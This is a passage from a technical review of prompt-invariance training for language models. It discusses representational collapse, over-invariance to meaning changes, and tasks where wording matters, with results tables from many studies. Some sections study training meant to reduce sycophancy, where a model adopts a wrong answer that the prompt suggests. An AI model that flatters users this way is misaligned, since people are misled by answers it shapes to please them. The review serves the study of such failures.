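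One remedy is to push apart the vectors of different pictures, called negatives, much as CoIN does with prompts. This rules out complete collapse but not necessarily dimensional collapse, as Jing and colleagues showed in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2022). One cause they found is the alterations made to the pictures. In a simple linear model, a direction disappears if the alterations vary more along it than the pictures do. By analogy, CoIN could lose a direction along which the wording of prompts varies more than their content.

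A second remedy is to stop the gradient on one side of the comparison. Chen and He introduced a method called SimSiam in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2021) and found that their model collapsed unless they stopped the gradient. A constant vector still has the lowest possible loss in SimSiam, so stopping the gradient works by changing the path training takes. Swarm distillation also stopped the gradient, but its models often collapsed anyway.

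VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2022) penalises collapse directly. One term of its loss grows when the standard deviation of any coordinate across inputs falls below a threshold, which rules out giving every input the same vector. That term alone would still allow every coordinate to be a copy of the first, leaving the representation with an effective rank of 1, so a second term penalises covariance between coordinates.

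Language-model researchers have mostly relied on the remaining option, a task loss that the model can't keep low without distinguishing its inputs, such as the cross-entropy term in PPCL. But a task loss protects only the distinctions that the task needs. If all the training questions are about sentiment, a model could lose its representation of dates and still have a low loss.

### A text model that collapsed

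Dinh and Vo provide the clearest measurements of hidden-state collapse in a model trained on text. They studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict a vector that represents a hidden part of the input, rather than that part's words or pixels. One network processes the visible part, and a second processes the whole input to produce the target vector. The second network's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. At each step, each weight becomes 99.6% of its old value plus 0.4% of the corresponding weight in the first network.

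They argue that text suits this objective badly because a gap in a sentence usually has several good completions. For example, "tea" and "coffee" might be equally likely to complete "She drank a cup of ___", with their target vectors a distance Δ apart. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error lies halfway between the two vectors and represents neither drink. Its expected error is Δ²/4, which can fall only if the two vectors move closer together, and nothing in the loss penalises that. An ordinary language model avoids this problem because it can give both words a high probability.

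In their main experiment, Dinh and Vo trained a network the size of BERT-Large, with 1,024 numbers in each hidden state, on 100,000 English sentences. Effective rank on held-out sentences settled at about 4.66, jumped around step 9,340 and then fell to 1.57. The average cosine similarity between different sentences approached 1, meaning that nearly all of their vectors pointed the same way. A matching image model reached an effective rank of 4.7 to 4.85 and stayed there. Because this is barely above the text model's value before its collapse, the absolute value is weak evidence of whether a model is healthy.

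The text model's effective rank rose to around 500 on the training sentences while it was collapsing on held-out ones. Dinh and Vo attribute the gap to overfitting, but it is strangely large for sentences from the same source. They also argue that the model first failed to predict its targets and collapsed as a result, since the measures moved in that order. The collapse appeared in every run, but five repeat runs make the order less clear. In those, effective rank was near its minimum for the first five passes through the data, rose, and then collapsed again, and the similarity between different sentences was close to 1 almost throughout.

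An experiment by Dinh and Vo bears more directly on prompt variants. They trained several kinds of model on three million sentences, froze them, and tested how well their vectors supported two classification tasks, IMDB (whether a film review is positive) and SNLI (how two sentences are logically related). Every method except BERT and the JEPA compared two versions of a sentence. In one set-up, 15–20% of the tokens in each version were masked. In the other, one version was intact and the other had 15–20% of its tokens replaced. BYOL uses a moving-average target, without negatives or a variance penalty. Barlow Twins, like VICReg, penalises redundant coordinates.

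| Accuracy, % | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Text JEPA | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| BYOL, masked tokens | 50.2 | 34.3 |
| BYOL, replaced tokens | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| VICReg, masked tokens | 63.1 | 43.9 |
| VICReg, replaced tokens | 59.1 | 41.6 |
| Barlow Twins, masked tokens | 64.3 | 45.6 |
| Barlow Twins, replaced tokens | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| BERT, predicting masked words | 81.9 | 59.7 |

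BYOL stayed at chance when it compared masked sentences but did about as well as the other two methods when it compared sentences with replaced words. Replacing a word leaves the rest of the sentence visible, as a paraphrase does, so the model has much less to guess. This suggests that rewording causes less pressure to collapse than masking, even without explicit protection against collapse. But every method that compared vectors, including those designed to prevent collapse, did far worse than BERT. On one retrieval test, BERT's top 100 results contained 33.7% of the relevant documents, compared with less than 0.5% for every other model.

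Prompt-invariance training differs from these experiments in most important ways. It starts from a capable model instead of random weights, usually changes only an adapter, and often uses either a frozen reference or a task loss. A true paraphrase also leaves out nothing the model would have to guess, so the argument about several completions would apply only where one variant omits something that another contains, such as a date.

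### Agreement losses alongside a task loss

Adding a task loss seems to change the result. Nam (2026), in *DLLM-JEPA*, fine-tuned two language models that write by filling in masked tokens. The task loss trained them to restore the masked tokens, and a second loss trained them to use the vector for a text with 20% of its tokens masked to predict the vector for the same text with 70% masked. In LLaDA-8B, effective rank was 42–43 before this training, 42–44 after it, and nearly the same after fine-tuning with the task loss alone. The variance did not shrink either.

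In mathematics training, the hidden states still moved 1.3 to 3.6 times as far from the original model's states as they did in ordinary fine-tuning, yet the models lost less of their ability to restore ordinary text. Distance from the original is thus a poor measure of damage. The experiment shows that an agreement loss on hidden states need not reduce their rank. It does not show that prompt-invariance training preserves rank, because Nam's two inputs were masked copies of the same text.

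Dinh and Vo also discuss an experiment by Huang and colleagues on a related method, LLM-JEPA, in which a model wrote regular expressions (formal search patterns) from descriptions. Accuracy was 0.00% with the agreement loss alone, 57.29% with the language-modelling loss alone, and 70.42% with both. Dinh and Vo take the 0.00% result as support for their theory, but accuracy would probably be close to zero even without collapse, because the agreement loss never trains the model to write a regular expression.

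An older method even carries the opposite claim in its name. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020), Aghajanyan and colleagues introduced R3F, which adds random noise *z* to the vectors that represent the input tokens and penalises any resulting change in the output distribution:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{R3F}}=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+z)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+z)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big].$$

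R3F is an invariance objective that creates variants with small random noise instead of paraphrasing. Aghajanyan and colleagues reported that it reduced representational collapse compared with ordinary fine-tuning. By "collapse" they meant that a pretrained model loses features useful for other tasks while it learns a new one. They tested for it by freezing a fine-tuned model and training simple classifiers on its hidden states for tasks it had not been fine-tuned on. This test is arguably closer to what a user would care about than effective rank is. However, small random noise is a much milder change than a paraphrase and almost never changes what a sentence means. The R3F results show that penalising differences can help preserve information when a task loss is present and the variants really are equivalent.

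### A concentrated change is not a collapse

The most detailed look inside models trained for prompt invariance comes from Gautam and colleagues. They compared Gemma-3-4B with versions trained by ACT, MLPCT, AttCT and BCT, using 300 multiple-choice questions with a wrapper that suggested a wrong answer. For each method and location, they averaged the change in hidden states between the original and trained models on the same prompts to get one vector.

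Although ACT, MLPCT and AttCT compare different parts of the model, they produced similar changes. At layer 13, their average vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. BCT's vector was nearly unrelated to theirs at that layer and pointed partly in the opposite direction at layer 28, with similarities of −0.22 to −0.45.

The changes also seemed to follow a common route. Gautam and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicted the change in the MLP's output from the change in the attention output. With 2,560 numbers in each vector and only 96 pairs to fit, a close match means little by itself. But the same procedure explained only 20% of the variation for a control adapter trained on ordinary instructions, far less than for the three methods. In another test, they added a method's vector to the original model and then subtracted its effect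 on the hidden states at a later layer. This removed nearly all of the vector's effect on the answers, for BCT as well as for the other three methods.

Finally, they copied a single hidden state, at the last token of the prompt and layer 26, from the ACT-trained model into the original. They tested this only on prompts where the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and the trained model was right. The patched model answered 78% of these prompts correctly, which is also the share of the accuracy gain it recovered, since the original scored 0% by selection and the trained model 100%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because by layer 26 the last token's hidden state may already contain most of the decision about which letter to write. If so, the patch copies an answer along with the mechanism that produced it. States from earlier layers recovered little. So did states from the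 BCT-trained model, but BCT had barely reduced this model's sycophancy, so there was little to transfer.

None of this implies dimensional collapse, although the phrase "a single linear pathway" might suggest it. The similarity is in how two models' hidden states differ, whereas collapse is a loss of variety among the states within one model. If training added the same vector to every hidden state, their average would move, but their covariance, and therefore their effective rank, would stay the same. More drastically, training might erase all variation along one direction. If the covariance had four equal nonzero eigenvalues, this would leave three and lower effective rank from 4 to 3. In Gemma-3-4B, that direction would be one of 2,560 in the hidden states.

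The sycophancy adapters in Gautam and colleagues' study had rank 8, so they could remove at most eight dimensions from the output of each matrix they modified. This limit applies to the ordinary rank of a single matrix. An adapter could still lower effective rank considerably by amplifying one direction. Gautam and colleagues do not report effective rank, so their analysis does not show whether it changed.

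### Measurements before and after prompt-invariance training

No study appears to have published the effective rank of a language model's hidden states before and after prompt-invariance training. Hejabi and colleagues came closest. Before and after training Qwen2.5-3B with F²C, their majority-vote method, they measured cosine distances between last-layer hidden states taken just before the answer. F²C compares only outputs, so any change in the hidden states was a by-product.

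The hidden states for different wordings of the same request moved closer together on 10 of the 11 datasets. To check for collapse, Hejabi and colleagues averaged each request's states over its wordings and grouped the requests by correct label. They then measured how far each average was from the centre of its group, and how far apart the centres were. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Cosine distance, before → after | RTE | WinoGrande | Story Cloze | CB | WiC |
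|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between wordings of one request | 0.053 → 0.012 | 0.195 → 0.025 | 0.067 → 0.015 | 0.105 → 0.126 | 0.149 → 0.141 |
| From a request to its group's centre | 0.022 → 0.018 | 0.037 → 0.077 | 0.032 → 0.081 | 0.014 → 0.010 | 0.005 → 0.005 |
| Between group centres | 0.028 → 0.032 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.004 → 0.005 | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.002 → 0.002 |

The results on RTE were close to ideal invariance. The effect of wording shrank by about three quarters, and the two kinds of example moved slightly further apart. The three rounds of ANLI showed the same pattern more weakly. In WinoGrande and Story Cloze, the label records only which of two options is correct, so the group centres mean little, and the distance from a request to its centre mostly measures how far apart the requests are. That distance more than doubled. It also grew on COPA and HellaSwag. Training made different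 requests less alike on these datasets, which is the opposite of complete collapse.

CB is the exception, because requests moved closer together, as did the group centres, while wordings of the same request moved slightly apart. All three changes went in the wrong direction, but they were small, and so was the test set. On WiC, the states barely depended on the request even before training. Requests lay 0.005 from their centre, while two wordings of one request were 0.149 apart. F²C therefore had little content to preserve on this dataset, which fits with the model's nearly uninformative majority answers.

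These distances make complete collapse very unlikely on most of the datasets, but they don't rule out dimensional collapse, because states spread along a single line can be further apart on average than states spread in every direction. On WinoGrande, for example, the requests might have moved apart mainly along a line from one answer to the other while their other differences shrank. Computing the effective rank of the same averaged states would show whether they vary in only a few directions.

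Even that measurement would need a control, because ordinary training also changes effective rank. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through pretraining in two families of models. It fell quickly at first, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. Much of the models' improvement at answering factual questions came during the second fall, so a falling rank can accompany better performance. After pretraining, the effective rank of an 8B Llama model rose during supervised fine-tuning and during training on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning made the model better at solving competition problems within 16 attempts but worse within 256, which suggests that its attempts had become less varied. According to *ShiftRAG* (2026), models trained for both search and text generation generally have a lower effective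 rank in their deeper layers than the models they started from.

BCT is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses. If this kind of fine-tuning normally raises effective rank, an unchanged rank after BCT could hide a loss, and a fall after some other method might have nothing to do with invariance. A suitable control for BCT would train the same adapter for the same number of steps on the same responses, but with clean prompts instead of wrapped ones. For ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, the instruction-trained adapter that Gautam and colleagues used in their linear-map test could serve as a first comparison. They have already trained all the models involved, so measuring effective rank would only require running the models on some text.

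## Missed changes of meaning: when robustness makes a model less sensitive

A model can give varied answers, keep varied hidden states and still miss the one word that determines the right answer. Suppose two customers send a shop identical messages, except that one says the purchase is 14 days old and the other says 40. The right answer is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. A model that has learned to disregard small differences between prompts may say "yes" to both, while still answering questions about opening hours and deliveries correctly. Tests for collapse would not detect this over-invariance.

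Researchers first measured this loss of sensitivity to changes of meaning in image classifiers, between 2018 and 2020. Those models are now outdated, but the argument behind the results applies to prompts with little change.

### Robustness within a fixed distance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. In the usual kind, a tiny alteration changes the model's answer although the right answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined the opposite kind. If *o*(*x*) is the label a person would give and *G*(*x*) is the network's output, or the values at one of its layers, then an invariance-based adversarial example for *x* is another input *x*\* with

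$$o(x^*)\neq o(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(x^*)=G(x).$$

To find such inputs, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. Its last layer contains 1,000 scores, one for each category of object, and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same scores as the first. A search on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, produced similar failures. Nobody had trained these networks to be robust. The researchers attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, which does not train a network to use every feature of an object once a few are enough to classify it.

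Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training for robustness can make the problem worse. A common method trains a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a training image. But distance between pixels is a poor guide to meaning. An image far from a picture of a 3 may still show a 3, while a nearer one shows a 5. If ε is too small to reach the 5, the classifier may still get the distant 3 wrong. If ε is large enough to include the distant 3, it also includes the 5, and the classifier is trained to call the 5 a 3. Finding a distance measure that never has this problem is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could use it to label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

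Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They limited how far any pixel could change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the test image to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered images. When pixels could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of these people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

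On the program's successful images, an ordinary network agreed with the new human labels 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist small changes, agreed 8% of the time. These percentages come from about 37 images, but in a separate experiment, networks trained with a larger ε also agreed with people less often.

The most striking case was a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, no change within the 0.4 limit could alter its correct answer. On all 100 of the program's images, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had relabelled 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that never changed its answer would do about as well. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the correct answer stays the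 same for every change within the limit.

All these networks scored 99% on unaltered digits. MNIST contains few images halfway between a 3 and a 5, so a classifier can ignore the difference without losing accuracy on the standard test. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made the robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended one.

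An invented task in Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, shows that a classifier can miss a change in the correct answer even if it ignores only a little of its input. The task is to say which of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point in 500 dimensions lies on. A classifier that ignores ten of the dimensions is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary test points. But one can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored dimensions without changing the classifier's answer. If dimensional collapse removed a few minor directions from a language model's hidden states, the model might likewise do well on ordinary tests but miss some changes of meaning.

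The trade-off is not mathematically necessary, however. A linear map stretches some directions more than others. Its largest stretch determines how much an irrelevant change can affect the output, and its smallest determines how little a relevant change can affect it. The two can vary independently. The problem in the digit experiments came from requiring invariance to the wrong changes.

### What wrongly paired prompts cost

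In prompt training, the trainer's list of variants takes the place of the distance ε. Suppose the list contains *N* pairs of prompts, and in a share *q* of them the two prompts actually need different responses. A perfectly consistent model gives both prompts in a pair the same response, so it is wrong on at least one prompt in each of those *qN* pairs. The list contains 2*N* prompts in total, which gives

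$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\frac{qN}{2N}=\frac q2 .$$

The two customers form such a pair if a paraphrasing program has turned 14 into 40. Answering at random doesn't reduce the expected number of errors. If the model says "yes" to each message with probability *p*, its chance of error is 1 − *p* on the first and *p* on the second, which adds up to an average of one error per pair, whatever *p* is.

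If one pair in ten is wrong, a perfectly consistent model therefore fails on at least 5% of the prompts, however capable it is. In BCT, a model that answered every clean prompt correctly and repeated each response on the wrapped version would make all its mistakes on wrapped prompts, where its error rate would be *q*, or 10%.

If the model still gives different responses in a share *d* of the wrong pairs, the bound weakens to (1 − *d*)*q*/2. The bound also assumes that no single response is right for both prompts. This assumption can fail for a model that writes full sentences, unlike a yes/no classifier, because "We accept returns within 30 days of purchase" would correctly answer both customers. The bound covers only the prompts on the list. A model might learn from a few wrong pairs that numbers rarely matter and then make mistakes on many other prompts, or it might treat those pairs as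 exceptions.

Estimates of *q* are rare, but one is high. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase instructions for robots. They kept a paraphrase only if a second model judged it equivalent and a measure of sentence similarity exceeded a threshold. One of the researchers then read 240 of the paraphrases that had passed and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. At that rate, a perfectly consistent model would fail on at least 16% of the prompts. Another reader might be more lenient, but the result suggests that automatic filters miss many changes of meaning.

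Negations are especially risky. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) told GPT-4 to preserve the clinical meaning when paraphrasing questions about chest X-rays, but a second model rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used a negation pattern. Changes to numbers are easier to catch. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a program that accepts a paraphrased maths question only if it contains the same numbers as the original. This check would catch 14 becoming 40, but not a missing "not" or two swapped numbers.

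### Synonyms and opposites

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) ran the closest language counterpart to the digit experiments in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They call a model fickle if its answer changes when the meaning doesn't, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when it should change. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from Quora have the same meaning.

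The test for fickleness replaced words with synonyms until the model's answer changed or no synonyms were left. The test for obstinacy replaced one word with its antonym and counted the cases where the answer stayed the same. In one case, "sameness" replaced "difference" in the question "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", but BERT still judged it a duplicate of a question about the difference.

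Chen and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods for making models robust to synonyms. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training, while A2T trains on altered examples designed to make the model give wrong answers. The table gives the results for BERT, including those for the balanced method they proposed.

| BERT, % | MNLI: accuracy | MNLI: fickle | MNLI: obstinate | QQP: accuracy | QQP: fickle | QQP: obstinate |
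|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 90.8 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 | 90.7 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 | 90.9 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| Balanced training | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 | 90.8 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER made both models much less fickle and somewhat more obstinate. Obstinacy rose most for RoBERTa on MNLI, from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test hardly changed, so the test would not have revealed the increased obstinacy.

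Still, BERT was already obstinate in 57.5% of the MNLI tests before either robust method was applied, and SAFER added only about six points. A2T made BERT less fickle on both tasks without making it more obstinate, and on QQP its obstinacy fell by more than eight points. Chen and colleagues describe both robust methods as more vulnerable to antonyms, but these figures support that only for SAFER. When the tests added or removed a negation, SAFER made the models more obstinate on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

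The way SAFER chooses synonyms may explain part of the harm. It treats two words as synonyms if their word vectors are similar enough. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, so some of the "synonyms" may be opposites. In that case *q* would be above zero.

Balanced training uses both kinds of altered sentence. If *d* is the distance between the model's representations of two inputs, the version in the table minimises

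$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;m+d(x,x_{\text{syn}})-d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\big).$$

The second term is zero once the antonym version is at least a margin *m* further from the original than the synonym version is. CoIN's negatives usually differ from the original in many words, but the antonym version differs in just one, so the model has to represent that word.

Balanced training cut obstinacy by about two fifths on MNLI and almost two thirds on QQP, but it lost much of SAFER's robustness to synonyms. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. For example, "we should have some outdoor activities" follows from "we should go out and have fun" whether the weather in the preceding sentence is great or bad. A model that learned to change its answer for every antonym would score well on this test but do badly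 on such sentences.

### The same answer to a different question

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, tested a version of BERT that answers questions about a text or reports that the text contains no answer. They replaced names in each question with other names of the same type, looking for changes that made the model give its original answer with a higher probability. When they asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to following a Spanish attack, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%.

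With the largest search they tried in this comparison, they found such a question for 54.7% of the examples. They inspected 100 of these questions and judged that 84% needed a different answer or had none. This failure, which they call undersensitivity, was therefore common in a model that had received only ordinary training.

Adding randomly altered questions, labelled as unanswerable, to the training data reduced the rate to 18.9%. For names that had not appeared in training, the rate fell from 51.7% to 20.7%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 73%, but exact matches on questions with an answer fell from 70.1% to 66.1%, while accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. Part of the improvement thus came from the model saying more often that there was no answer.

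Newer models make similar mistakes when a problem resembles a famous one. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host opens a losing door and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant with the opposite answer, and several models still recommended switching. *ReverseMath* (2026) changes which quantity has to be found in maths problems, and reports that models sometimes still give the original answer. One model correctly calculated −1, but its response then ruled out a negative number of feet and gave 20, the answer to the original problem. The error was less common on newer benchmarks, which is consistent with models having memorised older problems during training.

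Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for the same thing in programming. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for coding practice, and changed important words one after another, such as "max" to "min". They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models from mid-2025 write programs for the altered problems. They then ran these programs on the original tests, which a program would pass only if it solved the original problem.

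When the function kept its name, 46% of the programs passed the old tests. A neutral name lowered the figure to 34%. Failing the old tests does not always show that the model adapted, because incorrect programs also fail them, and 8–15% failed before any change. Some of the programs that passed may reflect a reasonable guess, because a prompt that asks for a minimum but names the function after a maximum contradicts itself.

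The models also passed about 85% of the time after Ismailov and Asanova deleted most of the problem's description. (They report deleting 90%, but elsewhere they describe removing a tenth of the remaining words ten times, which would delete about 65%.) The function name and starter code were evidently enough to identify a familiar problem.

These failures probably come from memorised solutions. None of the tests compared a model before and after invariance training, so they don't show that the training caused the failures. The failures still matter for BCT, because it trains a model to repeat the original model's mistakes on wrapped prompts.

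### Measuring both errors together

A paired test measures a model's response to rewording alongside its response to a change of meaning, using the same starting material. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, built such a test, called LGIP, for models that score how well a caption fits an image. It uses 40,000 photographs with five human captions each. A program paraphrases each caption, often just by adding words such as "a photo of". It also creates contradictory captions by changing an object, a colour or a number. If *s*(*I*, *c*) is the score for image *I* and caption *c*, *c*′ is a paraphrase and *c*† a contradictory caption, then

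$$\text{invariance error}=\mathbb E\,|s(I,c)-s(I,c')|,\qquad \text{sensitivity gap}=\mathbb E\,[\,s(I,c)-s(I,c^\dagger)\,].$$

A third measure, the positive rate, is the share of cases where the original caption scores higher than the contradictory one. Random scoring would give a rate of 0.5. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
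| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP base (224) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 |

These results show no sign of a general trade-off between stability under paraphrase and sensitivity to meaning. EVA02-CLIP was the most stable under paraphrase and also among the best at rejecting contradictory captions, while the base version of SigLIP did badly at both. SigLIP large is the closest example of a model that is stable because it ignores the caption's meaning. Its invariance error was only slightly higher than OpenCLIP's, but it preferred the true caption barely more often than chance. A model whose scores all lie close together will automatically have a small invariance error, so this measure needs to be read alongside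 the sensitivity gap. EVA02-CLIP's sensitivity gap was six times its invariance error, while SigLIP large's gap was less than a sixth of its error.

Lee attributes the difference to how the models learned to match images with text. That may be right, but a fault in how the test supplied text to SigLIP could have the same effect, and it is strange for a capable model to do worse than chance when the caption names the wrong object. Even the better models had trouble with numbers. EVA02-CLIP scored the true caption higher 95% of the time when the false caption named the wrong object, and 75% when it gave the wrong number.

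PSF-Med uses 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases. Sadanandan and Behzadan counted how often a model's yes/no answer flipped between wordings, then checked whether its answers depended on the image. They ran this check on three models, using questions about whether a finding was present, and replaced the X-ray with a plain grey picture or with a different patient's X-ray.

| % of questions | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | CheXagent |
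|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flips between wordings | 18.2 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| Same answer with a grey picture | 66.4 | 85.0 | 71.2 |
| Answer changes with another patient's X-ray | 30.8 | 19.6 | 26.4 |

MedGemma-27B flipped least and also depended least on the image, so some of its stability may come from answering using the question alone. CheXagent doesn't fit this pattern, because it flipped most but depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B did. Three models are too few to establish a trade-off between stability and image use. The flip ranking is also uncertain, because MedGemma-27B flipped more often than MedGemma-4B (10.6% against 6.7%) when flips were counted per paraphrase across all question types from the same hospital.

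A low figure in the last row also doesn't prove that a model ignores the image. If 11% of patients have a given finding, two randomly chosen patients differ on it 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 19.6% of the time. A perfect model would then change its answer as often as MedGemma-27B did. The proportion of patients with each finding, or the accuracy on the swapped images, would show whether the model uses the image.

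Two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma-4B show more clearly that greater consistency can come with either lower or higher accuracy. Fine-tuning changed weights in all 34 layers of the first version, but only in layers 15–19 of the second. The first had the lowest flip rate of any model on X-rays from a Boston hospital, at 3.3%. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it flipped less often than the original MedGemma-4B (10.3% against 13.1%), but its accuracy was only 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original. The second version improved on both of the original's figures, with 7.5% flips and 82.1% accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan suspect that the first version had memorised patterns in the text, but they do not report the image tests for either version.

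They also reduced flips without training. In MedGemma-4B they found an internal feature that was active for formally worded questions and made the model less likely to answer "yes". Setting the feature to zero reduced flips from 15.6% to 10.8%. The share of answers that stayed the same when a grey picture replaced the image fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The model became more consistent while depending slightly more on the image, whereas one would expect it to depend less on the image if it had become stable by ignoring its input.

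One of the few comparisons of models before and after training on paraphrases comes from robotics. Li, Tan and colleagues tested models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. To test whether a robot needed its instruction, they gave it the instruction for another task in the same scene. If it still completed the original task, it was relying on the scene alone. Across three models and four sets of tasks, paraphrasing reduced success only where the robot depended heavily on the instruction. Elsewhere, apparent robustness to wording could mean that the instruction had little effect on what the robot did.

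One model, OpenVLA, needed the instruction for nearly all its success, and a paraphrase lowered its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. Li, Tan and colleagues then trained it on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. After this training, a paraphrase raised the success rate by 2 points instead of lowering it by 38, while a control trained on the original instructions still lost 32 points. The model depended on its instructions as much as before, but the researchers tested this by replacing the whole instruction with one for another task, which might not detect a robot that had stopped responding to a single "not". The training also showed the robot the correct movements for each paraphrase, so this was closer to using an ordinary task loss than an invariance objective.

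## Tasks that depend on wording or context

OpenVLA should have ignored the paraphrases that confused it, because they didn't change the robot's task. In other tasks the wording matters. A proofreader has to find typing errors that would make no difference in a question about a museum's opening hours. "Could you possibly send it?" and "Send it" make the same request, but a translator who renders them identically loses the difference in formality. A program that reads a model's response may need it in JSON, a structured text format, and be unable to use a paragraph containing the same information. A role described in the prompt, such as a retired sea captain, should shape every line of a story but have no effect on the answer to a sum.

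The facts stay the same in all these cases, so a trainer could check the facts carefully and still be wrong to pair the prompts. If training succeeds completely, the hidden states no longer contain the feature that distinguishes the paired prompts. A model that computes identical hidden states for "recieve" and "receive" can't report the spelling mistake at any later step. More generally, if a feature has *m* equally likely versions and the hidden states are the same for all of them, a prediction of the version made from those states will be right only 1/*m* of the time.

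A language model can in principle avoid this loss, because its prompt includes the request as well as the text. It could keep the spelling mistake in its hidden states, disregard it when answering a question and use it when proofreading. If *r* is the request, *t* a text with mistakes and *g*(*t*) the corrected text, the aim is

$$f(r,g(t))=f(r,t)\ \text{ when } r \text{ is a question about the content,}\qquad f(r,g(t))\neq f(r,t)\ \text{ when } r \text{ asks for the mistakes.}$$

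If the training data contain only questions about content, a model that ignores spelling only when it is irrelevant to the task has the same invariance loss as a model that no longer detects spelling at all.

### Rotated photographs

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how much an unwanted invariance harms an image model. They started from MoCo, which is a contrastive method like CoIN. MoCo makes two versions of each photograph by cropping and recolouring it. In some runs, they also rotated the photographs by random multiples of 90 degrees. They then froze each network and trained simple classifiers on its features to identify which of 100 kinds of object a photograph showed and which of four orientations it was in.

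| Accuracy, % | Which way up | Which object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo with both versions turned by the same angle | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| LooC with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Random guessing would identify a photograph's orientation correctly 25% of the time. Training with rotation cut MoCo's advantage over guessing by about half, from 36 percentage points to 18. Object recognition fell by only 1.6 points, so testing only object recognition would have missed most of the damage.

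In the third row, both versions have the same angle, so the loss no longer trains the network to ignore rotation, yet accuracy on the first task barely recovered. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that adjusting the input images doesn't easily restore the lost information. Some of the damage may instead have come from the rotated photographs themselves. A network that sees only upright photographs in training can learn what usually appears at the top, and random rotation removes that regularity.

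Their remedy, LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning), gives the network several sets of output vectors computed from shared features. One set should be the same for every version of a photograph. Another should ignore everything except rotation. Let *q* be the vector for a photograph in this second set, $k_{\text{same}}$ the vector for a version turned by the same angle, $k_{\text{new}}$ for a version with an independently chosen angle, and $k^-$ for other photographs. The loss for the second set is

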